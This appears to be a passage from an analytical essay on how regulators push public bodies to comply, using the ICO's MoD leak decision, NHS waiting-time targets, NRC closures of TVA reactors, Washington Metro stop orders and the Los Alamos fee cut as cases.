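The hardest test of the policy was a leak by the Ministry of Defence. In February 2022 someone working on the evacuation of Afghans who had helped British forces emailed a spreadsheet outside government, thinking it held a limited list of names. Including hidden data, it had about 33,000 lines. The ministry learned of the leak only in August 2023, when part of the spreadsheet appeared online. Hersey (2025) put the number of Afghans identified at almost 19,000. Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, estimated that almost 100,000 people were at risk, including relatives.

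The ministry told the ICO within days. On 1 September 2023 the ministry obtained a superinjunction, a court order that forbids reporting a story or revealing that the order exists. It lasted until July 2025. The ICO never opened an investigation, so it issued no fine or reprimand.

The leak happened four months before Edwards announced his policy, so the policy can't have caused it, but it could have influenced the ICO's response. According to Erdos, a deputy commissioner decided on 5 December 2023 that the ICO was not in a position to investigate. Eight days later ICO (2023) announced the £350,000 fine on the same ministry for a much smaller leak, the 2021 group emails that exposed 265 Afghans. Edwards said at the time that when a breach put lives at risk it was necessary "to apply the full sanctions of the law".

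Edwards set out his reasons in the ICO's *Explaining our approach to the MoD data breach* (2025). He considered this kind of harm egregious. But the ministry had been sharing names urgently to save lives, had responded thoroughly and had already spent a great deal of public money on protecting people. The ICO had recently fined the ministry over similar failings, and had few staff cleared to read the files. He concluded that the ICO could add too little to justify taking staff off other work.

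In Konisky and Teodoro's terms, K was high because of the secrecy, and T seemed low because the ministry was already dealing with the fault. This is a coherent reason not to punish the ministry if the only aim is to correct the ministry itself. But it gives little weight to the effect on other departments, which could see that a leak endangering thousands of lives had led to no penalty. Privacy lawyers and campaigners told Hersey that the lack of a penalty risked setting a dangerous precedent.

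Erdos disputed most of the ICO's reasons. The superinjunction expressly allowed the ICO to act in private. The ICO itself described the secret classification as a source of "additional handling difficulties", not as a bar to investigating. Under both the law and the ICO's guidance, an organisation's earlier breaches are meant to count against it. The ICO had understood the leak to be a one-off, but a freedom of information request later showed that the same unit had had 49 data breaches in four years, seven of them serious enough to report. Erdos also found that the ICO had kept no record of its decisions or the reasons for them at the time. It wrote its explanation after the superinjunction ended.

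Edwards's answers did not quite agree. When the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked whether the ICO had followed its usual approach, he replied "No" in the ICO's *2022 Ministry of Defence Data Breach* (2025), citing the superinjunction and the secrecy, although he thought the substance had been similar. *Afghan data breach probe would have been impractical, UK watchdog tells lawmakers* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reported that he gave the committee the same reasons in October. But *‘A few unrecorded meetings and a handshake’* (Bancroft) quoted him telling the same committee that the ICO could investigate top secret matters and had chosen not to because its staff were better used elsewhere. He also said, "yes we were relying on honesty."

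A regulator that relies on offenders' honesty loses most of its chance of catching them. The ministry could expect a penalty only if it told the ICO something damaging about itself.

The bargain Edwards had offered in 2022 was not going well either. In July 2025 he wrote to the minister responsible that the government had made some progress but needed to go "further and faster". He asked it to fully carry out the recommendations of its own information security review, which had followed the Northern Ireland police leak almost two years earlier.

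### Reprimands in 2026

The ICO has continued to reprimand public bodies. In August 2026 it reprimanded ACRO, the national criminal records office, for failures to update and monitor its systems that had led to a breach in 2023 (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Criminal Records Office After 2023 Breach*). A reprimand that comes three years after a breach may well reach managers who had nothing to do with the fault.

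Three more reprimands followed in October. Data Cymru, which handles data for Welsh councils, received one after a ransomware attack exposed the personal information of 3,300 people, including children (Eichler, 2026: *Data Cymru reprimanded over failings that exposed children's data*). Staffordshire Police received another for a breach involving domestic abuse (Muncaster, 2026: *ICO Reprimands Staffordshire Police After Domestic Abuse Breach*).

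London's Metropolitan Police received a reprimand together with an enforcement notice, a legally binding order to put something right. The case concerned privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). Edwards had promised more of these notices in 2022, but the reviewers found that the ICO had used them less than expected, and Erdos counted none under the British GDPR in 2024–25. The Metropolitan Police could pay a fine or accept a reprimand and carry on as before, but it cannot lawfully ignore an enforcement notice.

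## Incentives that act on officials' careers and reputations

A fine has little effect on a public manager if a treasury refunds it or the manager cares little about the organisation's budget. Governments and campaigners have therefore also targeted things officials value personally, such as their jobs and their standing with colleagues. Their main methods have been publishing how well public bodies perform, tying managers' jobs to results, and making a named person answer to a legislature.

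In the compliance rule, this kind of pressure replaces F × r × w with a single term, L, which is the manager's own loss if someone penalises the breach. He obeys if

E < p × L

where E is the effort and political trouble that obeying costs him. A treasury cannot refund L, although a friendly minister might find a dismissed manager another post. The chance of a penalty, p, matters as much as it does for fines.

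### Telling customers about bad water

In 1996 the US Congress required every community water system to produce an annual report for its customers, listing any breaches of the drinking-water rules. The first reports covered 1998. Systems with up to 500 customers had to provide the report only on request. Larger systems had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it.

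Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts and found that the larger utilities, which had to mail their water quality reports, cut their violations by 30% to 44%. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, studied 46,900 systems nationwide from 1990 to 2001. They matched each system above a size threshold with a similar one below it and compared how their violations changed once the reports began. Having to publish a report cut health violations by about a third, from a low average of 0.119 per system per year, and the effect lasted through the end of the study period. Mailing the report made no clear further difference.

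The national result has some weak points. It pools public and private systems, which each make up about half of the sample. It disappeared in one version of the analysis that left out systems with more than 10,000 customers, so larger utilities may account for much of it. It also concerns recorded violations, which utilities can influence. Under the rule on coliform bacteria, a large system was in violation if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive, so three positive samples broke the rule if the system took 40 samples but not if it took 60. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found in *Sampling out* that Massachusetts systems were taking extra samples to stay within the limit.

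It is unclear why the reports worked, since customers cannot switch water suppliers. Baker and colleagues doubted that political pressure was the cause, because utilities responded about equally in rich and poor counties and in Democratic and Republican ones. They thought operators had probably learned from preparing the reports, but utilities already knew about their violations, having reported them to regulators for years. Embarrassment would fit the evidence equally well, because a manager may dislike telling his neighbours that their water failed a test, however they vote.

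Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe a Wisconsin experiment by the health researcher Judith Hibbard and her colleagues. They published a ranking of 24 hospitals by deaths and complications, sent private reports to the managers of other hospitals, and gave a third group nothing. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups, so learning about their performance could not fully explain their response. Their managers did not expect to lose patients, and the hospitals lost few, if any. The managers acted because they were worried about their hospitals' reputations.

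Hibbard concluded that published ratings work when they rank organisations, reach a wide audience, are easy to understand and come out repeatedly. Scotland's health service published comparisons of hospitals' results but deliberately avoided making them look like a league table, and evaluations found that hospital staff rarely used them. Britain's data protection reprimands do not rank organisations either.

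### Rating Chinese cities

Ratings can also work where officials face no voters. Since 2008 Chinese cities have had to publish information about pollution, such as which firms broke the limits and how the city handled complaints. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, an environmental group, scores cities from 0 to 100 on how well they do this. A city that meets all its legal duties gets 60, and the other 40 points are for making the information easy to use.

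Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised experiment with a non-governmental group, reported in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*. They scored 50 cities that nobody had rated before, paired cities with similar scores, and picked one of each pair at random. The group published the scores of those 25 cities, and the researchers mailed reports to their local environmental bureaus. The other 25 never learned that they had been scored.

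| Average score | Before | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with published scores | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Cities with unpublished scores | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

Publishing a city's score raised it by about seven points. The first-year gap between cities with and without published scores is very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the second year's about six times in a hundred. The researchers picked cities they expected to respond well, so other cities might improve less. But unrated cities also improved if a city in their province had a published score, so the measured gap understates the effect.

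The scores measure openness, so a city with filthy rivers can still score well. In a later experiment, campaign groups helped to clean up badly polluted waterways by sharing their monitoring results with local governments, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality*, a summary of research from 2021.

The ratings may have raised cities' scores by informing the higher levels of government that decide Chinese city officials' promotions. These superiors judge officials partly on environmental results but find it hard to check what they do. A local scholar recalled only one large inspection of cities' disclosures in two years, after which the higher government publicly criticised the worst performers. The ratings gave superiors the same information for free. Public anger does not seem to explain the higher scores. Social media posts and news coverage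 about pollution did not consistently rise in the rated cities, and none of the 20 city officials whom the researchers interviewed described significant public pressure. The explanation based on promotion is plausible but not proven. Only five of the ten officials interviewed in the rated cities had heard of the ratings, though three said they had used the group's report to improve.

In the researchers' model of this relationship, a harsher punishment doesn't reduce the share of cities breaking the rule, because the central government responds by inspecting less often. Suppose inspecting a city costs the government 2, and catching a breach is worth 5 to it. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 40% of cities are breaking the rule. If fewer are, the government stops inspecting and more cities start breaking the rule, so breaches settle at 40%. If outside ratings cut the cost of checking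 to 1, breaches settle at 20%. Real governments don't adjust so neatly, but a regulator with few staff may well treat a larger fine as a reason to check less.

Rating governments in this way works only if a superior wants the information and can act on it. A city in China has such a superior, but a national ministry may not. The government must also tolerate the people doing the rating. One group ended up in court over its ratings of its own local government, and the authorities cancelled another group's plan to send thousands of volunteers to test rural drinking water.

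### Hospital managers' jobs

England's National Health Service (NHS) put managers' jobs directly at risk. Taxes fund the NHS, and public bodies called trusts run its hospitals. In the early 1990s, some patients waited more than two years for an operation. Governments set limits on waiting times but at first did little to managers who missed them.

From 2001 the English government gave each hospital trust an annual rating of zero to three stars, a system critics called "targets and terror". Six of the nine most important targets concerned waiting times. The longest permitted wait for admission fell in steps from 18 months to nine by March 2004. Top-rated trusts got more freedom from central control. Chief executives of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs, and six of the first twelve did (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, *Naming and shaming*, 2009).

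Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are useful comparisons because they ran similar health services without these threats. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for admission. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that 10% of patients on the list had waited that long in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Official waiting-list figures are hard to compare because governments count patients differently. Scotland's published figures left out patients who had postponed treatment or whose cases had low priority, who made up 28% of everyone waiting in December 2002. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) therefore used three datasets, some unpublished, in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* England improved relative to Scotland on all three. The share of patients waiting more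 than six months fell by about 20%, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%. The estimates shrank when the researchers allowed for spending or staff numbers, but they did not disappear.

Besley and colleagues compared individual trusts in England and Wales. Welsh hospitals had targets too, but managers believed that missing them brought extra money. This is an extreme form of soft budget constraint, since it pays an organisation for failing. In a typical English trust, the targets for 18, 15 and 12 months eliminated waits longer than each limit, and the nine-month target cut waits of nine to twelve months by two-thirds.

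The threat worked partly because the ministry was almost certain to notice a missed target, since hospitals counted their waiting patients throughout the year. The NHS was also getting much more money at the time, which made the targets easier to meet. Managers who faced the same threat without the money might have done much worse. Neither study can separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the threat.

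Ambulance response times suggest what the ratings added. All four UK countries had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. England set this target in 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services were reaching only about 40% of these calls in time. The target became part of England's star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service was close to 70%. Bevan and Hamblin found that England met the target and the other three countries missed it by wide margins. Scotland and Northern Ireland had later deadlines, but Wales had the same one as England.

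### What the targets hid

Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In these false records, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, instead of falling gradually as it does in accurate records.

Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them in time, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of patients were dealt with within the limit, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that they had been.

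Work not covered by a target could suffer badly. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, staff recorded 25 patients who lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Hospitals also altered their waiting lists. The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* examined nine trusts, and Bevan and Hood put the number of patient records affected at nearly 6,000. In five of the nine cases, the changes came to light only after outside pressure. Some of the alterations began years before the star ratings, so the threat to managers' jobs cannot have started them all. A minister's list in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, dates those at Salford Royal from September 1998 and those at St Bartholomew's and the London from 1996. Doctors were also under pressure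 to meet waiting-list targets before the ratings. In a survey of 558 consultants, almost 300 said they would treat patients out of clinical order to help meet the targets, and about a fifth said they had done so frequently in 1999–2000, according to Public Finance's *Waiting time targets put before urgent operations* (2001).

Junior staff altered some of the records by following established but incorrect procedures, while other changes looked like deliberate manipulation. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. A chief executive whose job depends on the figures has a strong incentive to call manipulation a clerical error, and the clerk may then take the blame for a practice that managers had encouraged or deliberately ignored.

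Nobody audited the figures systematically. The ministers who had set the targets wanted them to succeed and had little reason to look for fraud. Bevan and Hood compare this with the Soviet Union, where the officials supervising factories depended on the same production figures as the factory managers and often went along with false ones. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, they argue that a met target can mean that all is well, that unmeasured work has suffered, that the organisation has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or that the figures are false, and a government that sees only the figures cannot tell which of these has happened.

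Most of the fall in long waits in England during the NHS star ratings was probably real. Besley and colleagues found that hospitals at first met the targets partly by making other patients wait longer. This lengthened the average wait by as much as a month for two years, but the effect had gone by the fourth year. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a critical history of NHS waiting, cites research that found little increase in treatment and blamed distorted clinical priorities. But Besley and colleagues' national figures show that treatment rose and hospital death rates fell in England during the ratings, while neither happened in Wales. The researchers credit the inspections that also counted towards the ratings, because inspectors may notice neglect that doesn't show up in waiting figures.

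### Why accidents are harder to target

Waiting times work well as targets because every hospital has thousands of them to count, and patients know roughly how long they waited. Serious accidents are rare, so a manager's accident record is much weaker evidence of how careful he is.

Bevan and Hood point out that a surgeon's results for a single year can depend heavily on luck. If about 2% of patients die, one extra death changes those results greatly. An average surgeon who does 100 operations a year can expect two deaths, but will have four or more in about one year in seven through bad luck alone. A surgeon who is twice as dangerous can expect four deaths, but will have two or fewer in almost one year in four and look average or better. Sacking surgeons on a single year's figures would therefore remove some good ones and keep some bad ones.

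Publishing death rates can still help where an operation is common enough. In 1989 New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and identifying hospitals with unusually poor results. By 1992 it had the lowest adjusted death rate in the country. Bevan and Hamblin cite one account that attributes this to the bad publicity, and a study that found the system gave surgeons an incentive to turn away the most difficult cases.

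Nothing similar is possible for disasters. Suppose a well-run laboratory has a serious accident once in 200 years on average, and a badly run one once in 50. Over a director's three-year term, the well-run laboratory has a 98.5% chance of no accident and the badly run one has a 94% chance. A bonus for avoiding accidents would nearly always go to both directors.

Regulators can instead count smaller and more frequent events, such as minor leaks and near misses, but they usually depend on staff to report these. A laboratory where people report everything may record 40 near misses in a year, while a careless one may record five. A target to reduce near misses would punish the first laboratory, and its director could meet the target most easily by discouraging reports.

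According to Baker and colleagues, auditors estimated that American states correctly reported 76% of drinking-water health violations to the national regulator but only about 16% of monitoring violations. In *Beyond Violations*, Poli, Couleau and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a utility reports at all, then whether it takes enough samples, and only then whether the samples break the limits. A regulator who looks only at the limits will give the best marks to a utility that never tests its water. Whether managers carry out tests and repair known faults on time is a better basis for judging them, because these tasks are frequent and an inspector can verify them.

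### Someone to answer for the decision

A legislature can also question a named official about his decisions, even without a numerical target. Each British government department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to a committee of the House of Commons for how the department spends its money. If the accounting officer thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or wasteful, the officer can ask for a written order. The minister then takes responsibility for the decision, and the department normally publishes the order.

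In the summer of 2015 Richard Heaton, the accounting officer at the Cabinet Office, advised against a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children. Ministers ordered him in writing to pay it, and the charity closed that August. Heaton's objection made clear that the ministers were responsible for the decision.

This arrangement answers one of the main complaints about punishing individuals, that the person punished may not be the one who made the decision. A plant manager who asks for new filters and doesn't get them could point to a refusal that names the person who made it. Unlike the personal fines on Yonkers council members, the arrangement takes no money from anyone and leaves politicians free to vote as they like.

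It is uncertain how much the threat of questioning by a parliamentary committee changes officials' behaviour. Every British department has an accounting officer, so departments with one cannot be compared with departments without one. Committees mostly ask questions after the damage is done, often when the responsible official has moved to another job. They also cannot ask about what they don't know, and MPs could not question the Ministry of Defence in public about the Afghan leak while the superinjunction lasted. The threat is probably strongest for officials who expect to stay in public life and care what other senior people think of them.

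### Punishing faults and hearing about them

All these pressures make it more damaging for officials to admit a mistake. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme before the government withdrew its approval. Bevan and Hood use the trust as their example of an organisation that honestly reports its own failures. They worry that, under targets, such organisations will learn that honesty harms them, and more of them will start to manipulate their figures.

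An official who discovers a fault can report it or hide it. He does better by reporting it if

A < h × H

where A is what he loses by admitting the fault, h is the chance that someone finds out if he hides it, and H is his loss in that case. If admitting it costs him 10 and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty for hiding it has to be more than 50. If admitting it costs him only 2, a penalty above 10 is enough. Regulators can therefore hear about more faults by treating people who report them gently, by punishing concealment severely, or by inspecting often enough to raise h.

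In American aviation, pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they report an unintentional breach within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

If officials can escape any penalty by reporting a fault, they have less reason to prevent it. This is less of a problem with junior staff than with the people in charge. A nurse or an engineer often knows about a fault but has no money to fix it, so punishing her for reporting it achieves little. Her chief executive can pay for the repair, and if he has had her report for six months and done nothing, the regulator loses little information by holding him responsible.

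## Incentives that act on permission to operate and on funding

A regulator usually cannot dismiss another public body's managers, even for serious misconduct. But it may be able to stop the body's work, and a funder can withhold money the body has not yet spent.

### Losing time instead of money

Public managers do not keep any surplus, but many of them, and the politicians who back them, care a great deal about getting the work done. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority's supporters went to Congress because they wanted the Tellico Dam finished. A stop order halts the work until the managers correct a fault. Even if the treasury pays the wages of idle staff, it cannot make up for six months in which a reactor made no power or a laboratory ran no experiments.

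A stop also removes most of the gain from the breach. After a fine, a public body can pay up and carry on without the safety measure. After a stop it cannot restart until it has installed the measure, so leaving it out only put off the expense. The body does better to install it at the start if

C < p × (C + D × V)

where D is the length of the stop in months and V is what a month of lost work is worth to the managers, measured by how much of their budget they would give up to avoid it. In the invented case the measure costs 10 million and the chance of a penalty is 30%. If a stop would last four months and the managers value each month at 8 million, the right-hand side is 0.3 × (10 + 32) million, or 12.6 million, and they install the measure. A fine of 32 million would come to only 9.6 million even if they bore all of it and minded the loss as much as a firm does.

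However, V can be close to zero. California was late in building a computer system and New York City was failing to house homeless people, so ordering either to stop work would have achieved nothing. A stop order suits a public body that wants to continue an activity it is carrying out dangerously.

### Licences, stop orders and approvals

A licence is permission that an organisation needs before it may operate. The regulator can attach conditions to it, suspend it or take it away. A stop order halts an activity already under way, and the activity continues until the regulator issues one.

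Some regulators also require approval before each step. The operator of a new reactor might have to ask before loading fuel and again before raising the power. If the regulator does nothing, the work cannot proceed. This matters when the operator is a public body, because regulators hesitate to punish other governments. That hesitation leaves a dangerous plant running if the regulator has to order it to stop, but keeps the plant idle if it needs approval to run.

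Withholding a licence put much more pressure on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) than a fine did. TVA resisted paying a $29,000 fine from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, because of a dispute over whether one federal agency could penalise another. The NRC replied that it could not license TVA's new Sequoyah plant until they had settled the question. The fine was trivial, but TVA needed the licence to open the plant, and it paid in January 1980, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #89*.

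### The reactors TVA closed in 1985

Fines had much less effect on how TVA ran its plants. Between 1981 and 1984, NRC inspectors recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry, TVA's three-reactor plant in Alabama, and the NRC imposed more than $413,000 in penalties, according to GAO's *Efforts to Ensure Nuclear Power Plant Safety Can Be Strengthened* (1987). The penalties averaged about $100,000 a year, while TVA's power business took in about $5.4 billion in 1994.

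In July 1984 the NRC ordered TVA to carry out an improvement programme. That September, according to *Browns Ferry Unit 2*, a history of one reactor's closure, TVA's own safety reviewers found that engineers at the plant expected managers to return to "the old way of doing business" once they had placated the NRC. The engineers also thought one emergency cooling system was so unreliable that they were afraid to test it in case it broke.

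Unit 2 had just closed for refuelling. After serious incidents at Unit 3, TVA announced in March 1985 that all three reactors would stay closed until it had fixed its management problems. In August it also closed both reactors at Sequoyah because it could not be sure that their electrical equipment would survive accident conditions.

The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to close a plant when it lacks reasonable assurance that the plant is safe. The NRC never used that power on TVA, and all five closures were officially voluntary. But on 17 September 1985 the NRC wrote that the improvement programme had failed and demanded a new plan for all of TVA's nuclear plants. It made the demand under a rule that requires licence holders to supply whatever information the NRC needs to decide whether to suspend or revoke a licence. When the NRC later approved a routine change to Sequoyah's licences, it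 added that the change did not permit TVA to operate until TVA had dealt with the letter. TVA had closed the reactors itself but needed a vote of the NRC's commissioners to reopen them.

It is debatable how far the NRC caused the closures, though its part in keeping the plants closed is much clearer. NS Energy describes TVA as having lost confidence in its own ability. The September letter came too late to explain the decision in March, but TVA had by then been through more than a year of enforcement meetings and a formal order. Steven White, the admiral TVA brought in to run its nuclear programme, told the commissioners that their findings had "caused the shutdown of five licensed plants", according to the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Sequoyah Restart* (1988). He was asking for their permission at the time, so he had reason to flatter them.

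The closure changed far more than the fines had. By March 1988 White had hired 48 senior managers and 487 less senior ones from outside. TVA had used more than 50 separate systems to track its promises to the NRC, and he replaced them with one. Rewriting the procedures at Sequoyah alone had cost over $12 million, and the work was not finished.

The long closure also revealed problems that years of inspections had missed. *Browns Ferry Unit 2* reports that TVA's inspector general examined 100 people in key nuclear jobs in 1987 and found that 28 lacked the required qualifications. In 1988 the plant still did not fully meet fire rules that the NRC had adopted after a serious fire there in 1975.

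TVA was ready to restart the first Sequoyah reactor after two and a half years. Browns Ferry 2 reopened in May 1991, 6.7 years after it closed, and TVA put the cost of the improvements at $1.3 billion. Unit 3 was still closed in 1995. Unit 1 stood idle for about 22 years, though probably as much for business reasons as regulatory ones, because TVA did not approve its restart until the other two were running. Nuclear Engineering International put the cost of that restart at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion.

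TVA could afford all this because its budget constraint was soft. GAO's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1995) found that TVA owed $26 billion, largely because of construction delays, cost overruns and closures in its nuclear programme. It could keep borrowing because lenders assumed that the federal government stood behind it. It also kept the cost of $14 billion of nuclear plant that produced no power out of its electricity prices, which had been stable since 1988. So TVA acted to get its reactors back, not because financial pressure forced it to. The soft budget probably also slowed the repairs. Coal and hydroelectric plants made almost 86% of TVA's power in 1994, so its customers could do without most of the reactors and had little reason to press for their return.

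### Washington's newest trains

In Washington, the regulator ordered trains out of service, and this affected the public the next day. A public authority set up by Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia runs the city's Metro. The three governments also created a separate safety commission, under an agreement that Congress approved in August 2017. That agreement is the legal basis for the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Order Keeping 7000 Series Trains Out of Service* (2021) and for an earlier order in October of that year.

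On 12 October 2021 a train of Metro's newest type, the 7000 series, derailed near Arlington Cemetery because a pair of wheels had moved outwards on their axle. Metro then told the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission for the first time that it had found this defect in 2017. Metro had found it in two to five inspections a year through 2020, and in 18 inspections in 2021 before the derailment, according to the commission's *WMSC Meeting Minutes* (2021).

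Five days after the derailment, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Order Removing 7000 Series Railcars From Revenue Service* (2021) gave Metro until five the next morning to take every 7000-series car out of service. It also required Metro to find the cause and carry out a plan for bringing the cars back safely. The 748 cars made up about 60% of the fleet. The MoCo Show's *Beyond MoCo* reported that trains ran only every half hour on all lines that Monday.

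In December the commission accepted a plan to return up to 336 cars to service and inspect them every seven days. According to Luczak's *WMATA 7000-Series Cars Sidelined, Again*, Metro would then wait 90 days before releasing any more. On 29 December the commission found that Metro had released cars that did not meet the plan's criteria, and ordered the whole series out of service again. Cars began to return in June 2022.

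In June 2026 Metro asked the commission to lift the orders, and the commission agreed that August, nearly five years after the derailment. According to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders* (2026), Metro had by then rebuilt the axles of all 748 cars with a tighter fit between wheel and axle, trained its mechanics to measure the wheels and given them calibrated digital gauges. Its track and railcar engineers had also begun regularly reviewing data that some of the cars were already collecting. The commission required Metro to keep these measures in place.

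The derailment and the federal investigation would have embarrassed Metro into doing something anyway, so the orders don't account for all of this. But Metro had known about the defect for four years without fixing the axles, and in December, only weeks after the derailment, it broke the terms of its own plan. The commission responded by taking the trains out of service again, whereas a regulator that had fined Metro in October would have had to begin a new case.

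The orders delayed passengers who had done nothing wrong. The complaint that a fine punishes the public twice therefore applies to a stop order too, and more visibly. But passengers who wait half an hour at least get a train whose wheels are not working loose, whereas a fine takes money from the service without removing the danger.

### Why regulators seldom stop anything

When GAO reviewed the NRC's record in 1987, the NRC had ordered only five operating plants to close in 25 years. It had no written guidelines for closures, and its commissioners could not agree on what would justify one. GAO examined five other plants that ran for years with serious faults known to the NRC. Four closed only when the owner decided to close them or an incident made it impossible to keep operating.

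The NRC could also be inconsistent. In March 1987 it closed Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, because operators had been asleep in the control room. It had a similar concern there almost two years earlier but did not close the plant. *Browns Ferry Unit 2* points out that TVA's Browns Ferry plant had a much worse record. From 1980 to 1986 the NRC gave Browns Ferry the lowest of three grades in 52% of ratings, compared with 20% for Peach Bottom.

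Favouritism towards a fellow federal agency is probably too simple an explanation, even though a private company ran Peach Bottom. TVA had already closed Browns Ferry two years before the Peach Bottom order. The NRC was also slow to close privately owned plants, which made up three of the five in GAO's review.

Stop orders deter much less when regulators are reluctant to use them, as is also true of fines. A stop order that managers don't expect deters them no better than Becker's enormous, rarely imposed fine. Suppose a long stop would cost the managers in the invented case the equivalent of 200 million, but they think the regulator would stop only one offender in a hundred. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × (10 + 200) million, or 2.1 million. That is less than the 10 million the safety measure costs, so they leave it out.

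Partial restrictions, such as closing one reactor, limiting a plant's power or taking a third of the trains out of service, are easier for a regulator to use than a full shutdown because they do less harm to the public and provoke less opposition from the operator's political allies. GAO recommended that the NRC write down in advance which problems would lead to a closure. This would warn operators and give the commissioners a written standard to cite if a senator called to object.

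Requiring approval before each step avoids relying on the regulator's nerve, but the regulator then gets blamed for each day's delay. The body waiting for approval has every reason to complain to the politicians who want the project finished, and under that pressure the regulator may start to approve everything.

### Grants held back until a condition is met

A funder can reverse the default in the same way, by paying only when the recipient has met a condition. In 1984 the US Congress decided to withhold 5% of federal highway grants, rising to 10%, from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Every state had complied by 1988. No official had to decide to punish Wyoming or South Dakota, because part of their grants would be withheld unless they changed their laws.

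The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1987 but limited such funding conditions in 2012. Congress had threatened in 2010 to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if it refused to extend the health programme to more people, and the Court ruled that this was coercion. That money made up over a tenth of the average state's budget, whereas South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one percent under the earlier law. The US federal government may therefore withhold money to persuade a state, but not so much that the state has no choice.

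Washington's Metro has a safety commission partly because the federal government withheld grants. In February 2017 the Federal Transit Administration began withholding 5% of certain transit grants from Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, which had missed a deadline to set up a proper safety regulator for the system. Legislators had already begun work on the agreement to create the commission, so the withholding probably did more to speed up their work than to change their minds. The commission took over as regulator in March 2019. Some of the withheld money would have gone to bus systems in Maryland and Virginia that had no connection to Metro.

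Withholding a grant does not deter a recipient that would rather do without it. The council in Yonkers was willing to give up federal housing grants to escape its duty, so threatening to withhold them would not have worked. Withholding a grant can also defeat its own purpose if the grant would have paid for the repair. And the parent government can replace the lost money, just as it can cover a fine.

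### The fee at Los Alamos

The US Energy Department owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and hires outside organisations to run them. It pays each laboratory's running costs plus a fee, which is the contractor's profit. From 2006 to 2018 the contractor at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was Los Alamos National Security, a consortium that included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel.

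Part of the fee was fixed, and the contractor had to earn the larger, at-risk part. In its plan for the 2014 financial year, the NNSA (2013), the branch of the department in charge of the laboratories, divided the at-risk fee into five equal shares for nuclear weapons work, other national security work, science, operations, and leadership. Environment, safety and health together were one of six factors within operations. If the six had counted equally, this one would have decided about 3% of the at-risk fee. However, the NNSA judged the factors together and warned that a serious safety event might lower the other ratings.

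On 14 February 2014, a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos ruptured in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. The laboratory had treated the waste in a way that its permit did not allow. The accident contaminated 21 workers, according to *More WIPP Fallout*, a press release from the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The repository took no more waste for almost three years.

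The Energy Department cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for the year by $57 million, to $6.25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The cut was unusual, according to figures from the NNSA (2008) and from *Watchdogs Urge Energy Department to Slash Award Fee for Contractor* (2014), a statement by POGO, a group that monitors government spending.

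| Financial year | Fee available | Fee earned | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $73.3 million | $63.5 million | 87% |
| 2013 | $59.5 million | $51.9 million | 87% |
| 2014 | $63.4 million | $6.25 million | 10% |

The normal scoring could not have produced this cut. The NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated the laboratory "Unsatisfactory" for operations, "Satisfactory" for science and leadership, and "Very Good" for both kinds of national security work. Losing the whole operations share would have cost the contractor less than $10 million. The department instead used a clause about "first degree" performance failures, which covers accidents that cost more than $2.5 million to fix, to cut the fixed fee of about $17 million that the contractor would ordinarily have received whatever its ratings.

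A fee cut like this works in part the way a fine works on a firm. The loss falls on owners who want a profit and can replace the laboratory's managers, and the department that imposed the cut has no reason to refund it. By contrast, the government would very likely end up paying New Mexico's penalties for the accident, according to the NNSA's report.

### Losing the contract

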